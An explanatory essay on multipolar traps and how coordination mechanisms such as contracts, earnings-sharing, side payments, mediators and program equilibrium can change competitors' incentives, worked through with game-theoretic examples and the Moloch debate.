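# How Coordination Mechanisms Can Win Adoption from Competitors and Change Their Incentives

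## Multipolar traps and the idea of competing out of them

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each actor's best response to the others leads to a result that is worse for all of them. In an arms race, for example, each country spends more because the other does, and both end up poorer but no safer. This can happen even if nobody is foolish or malicious. The usual remedies come from outside the competition, such as a government tax on the harmful conduct or a treaty that forbids it.

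A less familiar remedy starts inside the trap, when someone builds a coordination mechanism designed to help its adopters do better against their rivals than they did before. A coordination mechanism is any rule, contract, institution or tool that lets actors make their conduct depend on what others do or commit to. Rivals then join out of self-interest. As they join, different conduct becomes advantageous, and the trap weakens without anyone having to become a better person. Whether this can work depends on what keeps actors in the trap, which a little game theory makes easier to see.

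### Three games

The players in a game are the actors, such as people, firms or states, whose choices affect the outcome. A payoff is what a player gains or loses from a combination of choices, measured in whatever that player cares about, such as money, votes or offspring. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for any of the players.

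In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other player.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better either way, so a player can choose it without predicting what the other will do. Both players therefore defect and get 1 point each, when they would have got 2 each by cooperating. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because defecting is also the best response to someone who keeps their word.

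The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but only catch hares alone.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player who cooperates gets 4 if the other player cooperates and nothing if the other defects, while a player who defects gets 3 either way. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p from cooperating, which is more than 3 only if p is above three quarters. People keep hunting hares because they doubt that the others will turn up, not because they would gain by cheating a partner.

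In a harmony game, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Fining every defector two points turns the prisoner's dilemma above into one. A lone defector now gets 1 instead of 3, and two defectors get −1 each, so cooperating always scores one point more than defecting. A mechanism might "solve" a trap in this sense, by changing the payoffs without changing the players' wishes or characters. A weaker intervention might turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, which is an improvement but leaves the players stuck at mutual defection unless each has reason to expect the other to cooperate.

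### Alexander's case for pessimism

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) gave multipolar traps their best-known name, Moloch, and a bleak forecast. Moloch is the god of child sacrifice and the central monster of a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name for a system that its participants hate but cannot stop.

His clearest example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution, and each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and removes one farm's waste, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. If k other farms run without filters, a farm earns 700 − k with its own filter on and 1,000 − (k + 1) with it off. Switching the filter off therefore earns the farm an extra $299 a month whatever k is, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma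 with a thousand players. Once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when every farm used a filter, but none of them would gain by switching back on.

The farmers in the example see the problem and agree to a pact, but one of them, Mike, declines to sign. He earns $999 a month while the signatories earn $699, and before long some signatories are tempted to follow him. A farmer can sincerely want the pact to exist and still prefer to be the one who stays out. Any voluntary mechanism has to address this incentive to stay out while others join.

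The fish farms are one of fourteen examples in the essay, which also include cancer and Congress. Alexander describes a general process behind them. Competitors for some good X get a chance to give up something else for more X. Those who take it get ahead, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone has about the same relative position as before but has lost what they gave up. He imagines rats on an island that is at its carrying capacity. A sect of rats that abandons art for foraging dies off slightly less each generation, and after enough generations no rat makes art. The process then repeats with any other value that can still be traded away.

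Plainly this has not happened to human beings, or not completely. Alexander credits four restraints, and expects technology to weaken every one of them.

The first restraint is spare resources. Animals that find a whale carcass on the sea floor have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the supply, and he thinks the present age is a similar period. Beings that could copy themselves at will, as software might, would use up a surplus much faster than people, who need nearly nineteen years to produce an adult. Physical limits are another restraint. A slaveholder who denies his workers food and sleep gets less work out of them, but this limit disappears if the work is done by machines that need neither.

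Many competitions also reward serving people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia will lose customers if its coffee gets much worse, and workers if its wages get much lower. But it can use a toxic pesticide without losing customers if they have not heard of it, and it no longer needs to pay enough to keep its pickers if a robot can pick the coffee.

Alexander thinks coordination is the only restraint that could last. It requires an agreement and some means of enforcing it. A government has both, and so does a class of students who shun cheats. But he doubts whether coordination can work at a large scale and whether the enforcers can be kept in check. The people who run such institutions compete for office and status, so the institutions fall into traps of their own. A society that coordinates must still either keep up with neighbours that do not or spend more and more on its defences. Communications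 technology helps people organise, but other inventions create markets that no authority can police. He concludes that only a single dominant power, ideally a superintelligent machine that shares human values, could end these traps for good.

Alexander does grant that people can reshape incentives, much as they can dig canals to redirect a river. But he says they do so only when they already have an incentive to, "which is not always". The question is then how often, and for whom, building or joining a coordination mechanism is itself a way to compete.

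### How tight the competition really is

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) objects that the world does not look like this. Mowshowitz reviews the fourteen examples and finds that the predicted disasters mostly haven't happened. Coffee is not routinely poisoned, employers mostly pay more than the minimum wage, most countries keep military spending to a tolerable share of their economies, and few people's cells become cancerous. He thinks people who despair are tacitly assuming that competitors must make any sacrifice that gives them an edge, which is true only where competition is perfect.

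In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he lists what the assumption requires: large numbers of buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information, and no transport costs. Under those conditions, price falls to the cost of production and producers have no slack, meaning they can do only what is optimal in the short run. Real markets nearly always break one of the conditions. He considers even the farmers' market, a stock example of near-perfect competition, highly imperfect. He also argues that a very harsh system undermines itself. Once nobody in it can spare the resources to raise children, maintain infrastructure or defend a norm, the system eventually meets a shock it cannot absorb and is replaced by something less depleted.

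Mowshowitz still thinks some markets are worse than perfect competition because firms enter hoping for profits later and then cannot easily leave. His example is ride-hailing. He also concedes that his reassurance does not extend to artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimiser. It may not hold in a more static and technologically advanced future either, because the shocks that now break up bad systems could stop coming. He calls that "a huge problem that needs more attention" and sets it aside.

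After those concessions, the two writers largely agree on the substance. Alexander accepts that the present has slack but says it is temporary. The list of disasters that have not happened is a good answer to anyone who thinks every trap is about to close, but it does little to rebut a forecast about the long run. That forecast is an extrapolation, and the essay offers no way to tell how far along the process is.

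Slack matters for competing out of a trap because a firm without it cannot spend money this year on a mechanism that will repay the investment in five years. If Alexander is right that slack is shrinking, the best time to build such mechanisms is while some remains.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* offers a different reply. It argues that Alexander is too gloomy because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that reducing their selfishness from 100% to 95% is enough to let niceness win. That may well be right about some groups of people, but it is less helpful where competition decides who remains in the group, because competition then eliminates the generous 5%.

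### Winning by cooperating

A year after the essay, Alexander illustrated the alternative in his short story *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). A Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival shows the creatures something lovelier, and they long for it, but they regretfully explain that they are built to want only conquest. So she appeals to that drive instead. She shows them how cells that join into a body reach new islands and out-multiply the cells that stayed in the swamp. She later makes similar offers to animals, which form packs and hives, and to warring tribes, whose chiefs find that trade and alliance enlarge their empires and make them richer. At each stage the creatures cooperate because it serves the drive they already have, and by the end of the story that drive has worn away.

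The story is useful because the other goddess fights back, always in the same two ways. With her left hand she turns the members of a group against it: tumours grow in bodies, lions leave the hunting to others and still eat, and generals stage coups. With her right hand she sets the new groups against each other, so that war between cells gives way to war between animals, then between tribes, then between states with missiles. Cooperation survives all of this in the story, but Alexander gives no reason why it must, and a fable is not evidence that it does in reality.

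*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* opens a sequence of posts by Jonah Wilberg on the forum LessWrong that tries to put both sides of the myth into mathematics. Wilberg's complaint about the standard reading of Moloch is that a single prisoner's dilemma has no history. Nobody in it is outcompeted or dies out, whereas Alexander's process is all about who survives. The better model, he argues, is one in which players do not choose at all. Each carries a fixed strategy, meets others at random, and leaves copies in proportion to its payoff. Theorists call this replicator dynamics: strategies that earn more than average become more common. If x is the share of cooperators, and π_C and π_D are the average payoffs to cooperating and defecting, then x changes at the rate

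x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

In the first table, a cooperator earns 2 when it meets another cooperator and 0 when it meets a defector, so it averages 2x, where x is the share of cooperators. A defector averages 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Defectors are therefore always exactly one point ahead, and cooperators dwindle towards zero from any starting share below 100%. The population's average payoff is 1 + x, which is 2 when everyone cooperates and falls towards 1 as cooperators disappear, and defectors' own average falls towards 1 too.

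In this model, preaching raises x only for a while. The one-point gap remains after a wave of converts, so x starts falling again. This result depends on strangers meeting once and at random. *Unpacking Jonah Wilberg's Goddess of Everything Else*, a response to the sequence, points to long-term interaction and dealings among kin as natural ways for cooperation to survive.

With the harmony payoffs, which include a two-point fine on defectors, a defector averages 2x − 1 and a cooperator 2x. The gap is the same size as before but now favours cooperators, who take over from any starting share above zero. Wilberg identifies this second model with Alexander's kinder goddess and draws practical advice from its contrast with the first. He argues that a treaty or a reform at one company fixes one dilemma but leaves the surrounding system unchanged. He prefers measures that raise the evolutionary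 fitness of cooperative people and organisations, above all forms of governance that spread because the people living under them do better.

This version comes closest to stating the proposal plainly, and Wilberg acknowledges a gap in it. He has one model in which cooperation always loses and another in which it always wins, but neither describes how a population gets from the first to the second. The stag hunt suggests that this transition may be hard. With its payoffs, a cooperator averages 4x, where x is the share of cooperators in the population, and a defector gets 3, so cooperation grows only once x exceeds three quarters. A mechanism that turns a dilemma into a stag hunt therefore still needs some other way to recruit most of its members.

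MolochDAO, a grant-making group whose members pool money and vote on how to spend it through software on the Ethereum blockchain, has adopted this idea as its programme. Its *Whitepaper Postscript* states the strategy in two lines: "First, we must win the race. Second, we must destroy the race." Players would remain rivalrous and self-interested, but under rules that make their self-interest support the common good. MolochDAO calls the two steps a paradox and promises to fund work on both. The winner of a race has the most to lose from abolishing it, and the postscript does not explain what would make the winner take the second step.

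Game B, a loose movement that grew out of a 2012 paper by the former technology executive Jim Rutt, is closer to this idea in its goal than in its method. In Denizen's podcast interview *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, the host reads the movement's wiki definition of Game B as a lasting win-win style of civilisation that would replace the present win-lose one, which members call Game A. Rutt is interested in building up from communities of roughly the size at which everyone can know one another. He and Hall, an entrepreneur and co-founder of the movement, talk about incentives under which everyone wins, but they don't require Game B to outcompete Game A on Game A's terms. Their first attempt is a cautionary example. The founding group started a political party, outgrew the idea, and then broke up in acrimony with at most about a hundred members. Rutt attributes the breakup to their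 never having discussed how to govern themselves.

None of these writers sets out everything that would have to hold for the proposal to work. It needs six premises:

1. The rivalry leaves room for mutual gain, so that one side's gain is not always the other's loss.
2. A mechanism can change the payoffs enough to make cooperating a best reply.
3. Joining pays early enough, while most rivals are still outside.
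4. Adoption spreads beyond the first members, including to people in Mike's position.
5. The new incentives last, even when members try to cheat from within.
6. The rivalry does not simply move to a higher level, between groups that cooperate internally.

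## Which rivalries leave room for mutual gain

A mechanism can attract rivals only if they have something to gain from dealing with each other. People who doubt that they do often call the rivalry zero-sum, but they use the term for three different situations. In a strictly zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss, so the two players have nothing to agree on. In a contest for a fixed prize, such as a contract or a province, only one side can have the prize, but both can usually gain from an agreement because fighting uses up resources on both sides. Finally, some rivals care more about outdoing each other than about how much they get, and whether they can agree on anything depends on how strong that preference is.

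### When the total is fixed

Suppose two players' payoffs always add up to 100, and without an agreement one expects 60 and the other 40. An agreement that gives the first player 61 leaves the second with 39, so the second refuses it. The only agreements that neither refuses give both the payoffs they already expected. If a third player shares the fixed total, two can gain together at the third's expense, as a cartel does.

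Strictly zero-sum games are rarer than they may seem, because the total has to be fixed in whatever the players care about, which may not be money or acreage. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto*, an essay from a series on cooperation, gives the example of a cake. Its size is fixed, but if the children want icing and their parent wants chocolate cake, everyone can get more of what they like. The essay also describes a salary negotiation, which is zero-sum taken alone because every extra dollar for the employee costs the employer a dollar. But both sides would rather agree on some salary than walk away, since otherwise the employer would not be hiring.

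An increase in total welfare can still leave some people worse off. In another of the essay's examples, an island's richest inhabitant loses $40 so that four poorer ones can each gain $10. A dollar matters more to the poor, so total welfare rises, but the richest inhabitant is worse off and has no selfish reason to agree. A voluntary mechanism has to leave each adopter better off, if necessary by having the winners pay the losers.

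### Fighting over a fixed prize

Economists often model wasteful fights with a contest that Gordon Tullock devised to study lobbying. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each spends what it likes, loses the money whether or not it wins, and has a chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x against the other's y therefore expects

100x/(x + y) − x.

If one competitor spends y, the other's best reply is to spend 10√y − y, which is 25 when y is 25. So if each spends 25, neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each has an even chance of the prize and nets 25 on average. Together they spend half the value of the prize, but their odds would be the same if each spent the same tiny amount.

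They can agree to avoid that waste. If both cap their spending at 5, the odds stay even and each nets 45. But if one spends 5, the other's best reply is to spend about 17.4, which wins the prize 78% of the time.

| Spending | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both keep to the cap of 5 | 45 | 45 |
| A spends 17.4, B keeps to the cap | 60.3 | 17.4 |
| Both spend 17.4 | 32.6 | 32.6 |

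The cap has turned a fight over a fixed prize into something very like a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides cheated, they would not stop at 17.4, because the best reply to 17.4 is 24.3, and one more round of replies brings them back to almost exactly 25. Cheating gains only 15.3, so a penalty of 16 for breaking the cap would be enough to deter it.

The room for agreement grows with the number of rivals. When n rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each nets 100/n². Ten rivals net 1 each, although they could expect 10 each if they drew lots for the prize instead. However, all ten would then have to keep their word.

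Rival states can both gain by avoiding war. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 30 from a war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that several standard explanations of war don't show what stops leaders from agreeing to such a division. These include the explanations that no world government restrained the states and that each expected its gains from fighting to exceed its losses.

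Large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even though fighting shrinks what there is to divide (Powell 2006). Suppose one of the two states will soon be much weaker, and its chance of winning will fall to one in ten. A war would then be worth −10 to it, so its rival could demand nearly all the territory. The rival might promise today not to do so, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. The declining state can still expect 30 by fighting now. Both states would prefer a lasting division to war, but they may still fight because neither can make the division last.

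Peaceful settlements also leave the fixed part of a dispute zero-sum. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their contested border, which China had largely imposed in 1962. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), this was a relative loss for India, which settled for less than it wanted, while China kept what it had. The agreement brought goodwill, but that did not change how the two had divided the land. A mechanism that spares both sides a fight can therefore succeed without making the contested land any easier to share.

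### Rivals who care about position

When competitors care about their relative position, an agreement can be worthless to them even if there is a lot of waste to avoid. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player values an outcome at its own points minus *a* times the other's. A player with *a* = 0 ignores its rival's score, and one with *a* = 1 cares only about the difference between the two scores.

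Mutual cooperation is now worth 2 − 2*a* to each player and mutual defection 1 − *a*, so each gains only 1 − *a* when both cooperate instead of defecting. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, which is 1 + 2*a* more than it would get by cooperating, and the advantage is the same against a defector. At *a* = ½, the gain from mutual cooperation has halved and the advantage of defecting has doubled. At *a* = 1, the players gain nothing from mutual cooperation, because their payoffs are equal to each other's whether both cooperate or both defect.

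This also means that enforcing cooperation takes a larger fine. The two-point fine that turned the dilemma into a harmony game works only while *a* is below ½. A fine above three points would make even a player who cares only about relative payoff cooperate. But such a player would have no reason to vote for it, because a rule that binds both players would leave their payoffs equal, as they were before.

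In Tullock's contest, the same preferences raise each rival's spending from 25 to 25(1 + *a*). Two purely relative rivals spend 50 each, which together equals the whole prize. The cap of 5 would save each of them 45, but neither would value the saving because its rival would save just as much.

Few people care only about the gap between their own payoff and their rivals', but competition can make people's success depend on that gap even if they don't care about it at all. In the replicator model, for example, giving everyone ten more points doesn't change which strategy takes over. Firms competing for survival, or politicians competing for a single seat, may be in this position whatever they personally want.

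### How much do states care about relative gains?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, realist and neoliberal institutionalist political scientists argued about how far rival states can cooperate. Both accepted that there is no authority above states. Realists hold that states must therefore look to their own security, while institutionalists think that institutions can still help states cooperate, and they often used the prisoner's dilemma to make their case. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misunderstood the realist position. In his account, a state will decline or abandon an arrangement, even one that brings it large gains, if it believes that its partners are gaining more, because their extra gains might make them more dangerous later.

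Grieco expressed this as a formula in which a state's utility is its own payoff, minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds it. He assumed that k is above zero even between allies. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) shows with an example that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's prose suggests. Suppose a state expects 25 from an agreement that will give its partner 60, a gap of 35. If k is 0.7, the agreement is still worth 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, so the state should sign. It should refuse only if k is above about 0.71.

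If the two gain equally, the penalty disappears whatever k is. The weight *a* used above equals k/(1 + k), which approaches 1 only as k approaches infinity. States that fit Grieco's formula would therefore welcome evenly shared gains but resist a lopsided division.

An even division may be hard to negotiate, though. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future together helps states enforce an agreement but can also delay reaching one. The longer the terms will last, the more each side can gain by holding out for better ones.

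Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance that benefits its ally more. Lieshout expects states to give a rival's payoff the most weight when the two are neighbours of nearly equal power, and less when they are far apart or very unequal in power.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had simply assumed different preferences. A state has reason to fear a neighbour's extra wealth if the neighbour could use it to build an army that would win, and much less reason if an attack would be hopeless. This seems to me the most hopeful idea in the debate for mechanism designers, because constraints are easier to change than preferences.

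Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. A calculation separate from his model shows why. Suppose each of eleven states cares only about the gap between its own payoff and the average payoff of the other ten. If two of them make a deal worth 1 to each, the average for each partner's rivals rises by only 0.1, so each partner values the deal at 0.9. If they were the only two states, each would value the deal at zero because the other would gain just as much.

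The nine outsiders are now 0.2 behind and have a reason to make deals of their own. If ten states eventually join, the last outsider is a full point behind and would also gain by joining. Once it does, all eleven are level again and no better off than when they started, because they care only about their relative position. Such rivals might therefore adopt, one at a time, a mechanism they would never have agreed to adopt together. However, the existing members would prefer to keep latecomers out, because each new member reduces their lead.

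Snidal also found that relative concerns matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, but they can still undermine cooperation. In the running stag hunt example, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 − 4*a* and defecting against one is worth 3, so any *a* above 1/4 makes defecting the better choice and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to worry about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that relative gains matter less to cooperation as the number of states grows, this time without relying on the assumptions Grieco disputed. But having more states helps only if each spreads its concern over many rivals. Two leading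 powers may watch each other and ignore everyone else, and Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central.

### Would a much larger surplus help?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about what advanced AI might make possible, Eric Drexler (2018) argued that rivals who expect an enormous increase in resources have less reason to fight over shares. He hopes for what he calls "Paretotopian" outcomes, in which almost everyone is much better off and almost nobody is worse off.

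His argument assumes that the value of resources is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling is worth as much as the one before. Suppose two sides each start with half of all resources. The table gives each side's gain or loss in doublings, first if they split the enlarged total evenly, then if one side takes 90% of it.

| Total resources | Even split, each side | Side that takes 90% | Side left with 10% |
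|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by half | +0.6 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Grow 1,000-fold | +10.0 | +10.8 | +7.6 |

Taking 90% instead of half adds about 0.85 of a doubling in both rows, so greed brings the same extra reward in each case, but a greedy side risks losing more when growth is larger. Suppose a side that tries to take 90% and fails ends up where it started. With 50% growth, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41%. With thousandfold growth, the chance must be above 92%, and higher still if failure means a ruinous war.

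Drexler qualified the argument in a 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The rivals must treat the expansion as a single decision. If they instead decided separately about each of ten successive doublings, a grab would be worthwhile at any step where its chance of success was above 54%. The rivals must also understand the prospect in advance, and in his earlier talk Drexler said he thought policymakers could not seriously discuss it.

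Abundance does not satisfy a player that cares only about how much it has relative to its rival. Taking 90% puts such a player about 3.2 doublings ahead in either row of the table. Drexler accepts that the value people place on status can limit his argument, though he thinks universal wealth would soften the problem. He considers the desire for power over others more troublesome.

Power may also become more valuable as resources grow. *Liberty by Design* argues that automation will make seizing power both easier and more rewarding. If it becomes easy enough, a would-be ruler's chance of success could reach even the 92% threshold. Fear that a rival will seize power lowers the threshold. If a side that accepts an even split has a one-in-five chance of later losing all its gains to the other, the split is worth 8 doublings to it instead of 10. Seizing power then becomes worthwhile at a 74% chance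 of success.

Drexler answers that defences could become strong enough for one side to hold far more resources than another without threatening it. He leaves the detailed case for later and says the question needs more research. Until someone makes that case, rivals who expect a thousandfold surplus still have to worry about keeping their share.

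## Contracts, mediators and payments that change a game's payoffs

Rivals who could gain from cooperating still need something that makes cooperation each one's best reply. A fine on defectors does this, but it requires an authority able to collect it, which rivals in a multipolar trap often lack. Game theorists have devised several alternatives that can be set up by the players themselves or by an outsider with no power over them. Most are easy to work through using the running prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0.

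### Contracts

Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator t points. A lone defector then gets 3 − t and the cooperator gets t. If the other player cooperates, cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 3 − t. If the other defects, cooperating pays t and defecting pays 1. Cooperating is better in both cases as long as t is above 1. With t at 1.5, the game becomes:

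| With the contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now half a point better whatever the other player does, so game theorists would call it a dominant choice. The contract adds no points to the game, and two players who keep to it pay each other nothing.

If the players care about their relative payoff, compensation deters defection better than a fine of the same size, because it raises the rival's score as well as lowering the defector's. For a player who puts weight *a* on its rival's score, the compensation t has to exceed (1 + 2*a*)/(1 + *a*). For a player who cares only about the gap between the scores, compensation has to exceed 1.5 points, while a fine would have to exceed 3. Such a player has no reason to agree to either.

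Signing has to be worthwhile too. If the contract binds only when both players have signed, a player who signs alone loses nothing and is back in the original game. The same clause would give Mike, the fish farmer who stayed out of the pact on filters, a reason to sign. If the pact takes effect only once all thousand farms have signed, Mike's refusal leaves every farm polluting, and he earns nothing instead of $700 a month. But the clause also gives every other farmer a veto. A stubborn or confused farmer can block the pact, and a shrewd one can demand money for his signature.

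### Sharing rewards

A contract of this kind has to define defection, and someone has to be able to detect it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose an agreement that doesn't mention conduct. Before the game, each player commits to keep a share s of its earnings and to divide the rest equally among the other players.

In the running dilemma, a player who defects earns 1 extra point and keeps a share s of it. A player who cooperates gives the other player 2 extra points and gets back a share 1 − s of them. Cooperating is therefore better if 2(1 − s) > s, which means that each player must keep less than two-thirds of its own earnings. Willis and colleagues use a version in which cooperating is worth 3 points to the other player, and there each player can keep up to three-quarters.

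The paper proves that some level of earnings-sharing will give every player a reason to cooperate in any social dilemma that fits its definition. If each of n players keeps 1/n of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the others, everyone receives an equal part of the total and so wants the total to be as large as possible. But when there are many players, each can have to give away nearly all its earnings. Suppose a fish farm gains $299 a month by switching off its filter and costs each of the other 999 farms $1. If every farm keeps a share s of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the others, a farm that switches off its filter keeps 299s dollars of the gain and bears 1 − s dollars of the damage. It therefore leaves the filter on only if 299s is less than 1 − s, which requires every farm to give away more than 99.6% of its earnings. Farmers would then have little reason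 to put work into raising fish. A contract with a $300 monthly penalty for switching off would keep the filters running, and no money would change hands because no farm would incur the penalty.

Players can share less of their earnings and still have an incentive to cooperate when each player affects only a few others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player dilemmas in which cooperating creates 3 points for others. If those points are split between the other two players, each player can keep at most three-fifths of its earnings. If the players form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only its neighbour, each can keep three-quarters by sharing only with the player whose cooperation helps it.

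Both kinds of agreement need something to make them binding. Courts can do this for firms and individuals, and so can smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically when set conditions are met. The players also need something they all value and can transfer to one another. Firms can use money, but a state cannot easily transfer part of its security, and a politician cannot transfer votes to a rival.

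### Promises that nobody else has to accept

The contract above takes effect only if both players agree to its terms. Alternatively, each player could make binding promises without anyone else's consent. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a dilemma in which every payoff is 2 points lower than in the running example. If each player promises to pay the other 1 point for cooperating, neither can gain by defecting, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

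However, Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found that such offers do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. A player can use a promise to restrict its own choices. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. The best outcome for the pair is that the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, which gives the first 1 and the second 2. If the roles were reversed, the first would get 2 and the second nothing. So the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if she swerves and he goes straight. This makes swerving so expensive for her that she is certain to go straight, and he has to swerve. She gains 1 without ever having to pay him, and he loses 2.

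The same trick can undermine cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. One player promises to pay a large sum if she herself cooperates, which commits her to defecting. She also promises the other player just over 1 point if he cooperates anyway. He does, because defecting would get him only 1, and she is left with just under 2. In the running example, mutual cooperation already gives her 2, so the simple promises of 1 point can still work, although only because players who are indifferent choose to cooperate. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, however, the trick would earn her nearly 2.5. Mutual cooperation produces 4 points in total, so however the players divide them, at least one gets no more than 2 and would do better by using the trick.

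Requiring every player's consent removes the problem. Geffner and colleagues first consider adding a vote after the promises, in which any player can cancel all of them. The second driver would cancel the promise of 20. With this vote, the players can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves each of them better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. Geffner and colleagues consider the veto unrealistic where promises are already binding, because it lets one player annul another's contract. A contract that needs every signature avoids this objection because it binds no one until all have signed.

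The paper also proposes a solution for players who can only make promises one at a time. In each round, every player may promise only a small amount, and the rounds continue only while everyone agrees. In its example, a joint project is worth 10 to one partner and −3 to the other, dropping it gives both 0, and a mismatch costs each of them 2. If promises need no consent, the first partner needs to offer only 1 point. Once the second partner expects him to go ahead, she loses 2 whether she joins him or pulls out, but she would rather they had both dropped the project. In the step-by-step version, he promises her 1 more point in each of six rounds, leaving him with 4 and her with 3. If either departs from the plan, they stop promising and drop the project. Each promise must be small because a large one could make that threat unworkable.

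Geffner and colleagues prove that small steps like these can achieve the best total payoff in nearly any finite game, and they compare the process to gradual disarmament. They prove that cooperation is an equilibrium, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee players will find it. Taking turns making offers may also help. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, it can let two players sustain a certain type of efficient outcome more often than making offers simultaneously.

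### Mediators and programs

Some mechanisms need no payments. In 2009, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed letting players delegate their moves to a mediator, which acts according to who has delegated. In the running dilemma, the mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for anyone who delegates alone. A player's own payoffs are then as follows.

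| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. A player can therefore join without knowing whether anyone else will. Someone who joins alone gains nothing, though, so an organiser may need to offer a bonus to attract the first members.

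With more players, the mediator's rule must trade robustness against fairness. If the mediator switches on the filters only when all thousand fish farms delegate, Mike gains nothing by refusing, but any one farmer can block the whole scheme. If it requires only 990, ten farms can refuse without ending the scheme and earn $990 a month each, while the farms that delegate earn $690. None of the 990 will leave, because one more departure would switch off every filter and reduce everybody's earnings to zero.

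A mediator also needs control over the players' moves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who let a navigation system choose their route. A fish farm could similarly let a contractor run its filter. A state is much less likely to give someone else control of its army.

In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, which needs no third party. Each player submits a computer program to choose their move, and each program can read the other before choosing. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1.

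Each player would commit to cooperating if the other did, but neither wants to commit first. Programs that read each other let both players commit at once. Cooperating only when the two texts are identical is fragile, however, because an extra space in one program makes both defect, even if they would otherwise behave the same way. Programs could simulate each other instead, but if each starts by simulating the other, they may never finish. Players also need to be sure that the program they have read is the one that will run. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best reply to another that always defects.

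### A sponsor with nothing but credibility

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study how much an outside sponsor would have to pay to get players to cooperate. The sponsor cannot change the rules, forbid any move or charge the players. It can only promise to pay them when particular outcomes occur. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that the players believe these promises and avoid dominated choices, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

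For any outcome the sponsor wants, the price is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to depart from it. If z is the desired outcome, U_i is player i's payoff and z_−i is what the others do in z, the price is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z_i, z_−i)].

In the running prisoner's dilemma example, each player could gain 1 point by defecting while the other cooperates, so the price is 2 points. The sponsor promises each player 1 point if both cooperate, and slightly more to anyone who cooperates alone. Cooperating then earns a player as much as defecting if the other player cooperates, and more if the other player defects. To make cooperating strictly better in both cases, the sponsor has to pay just over 2 points in total.

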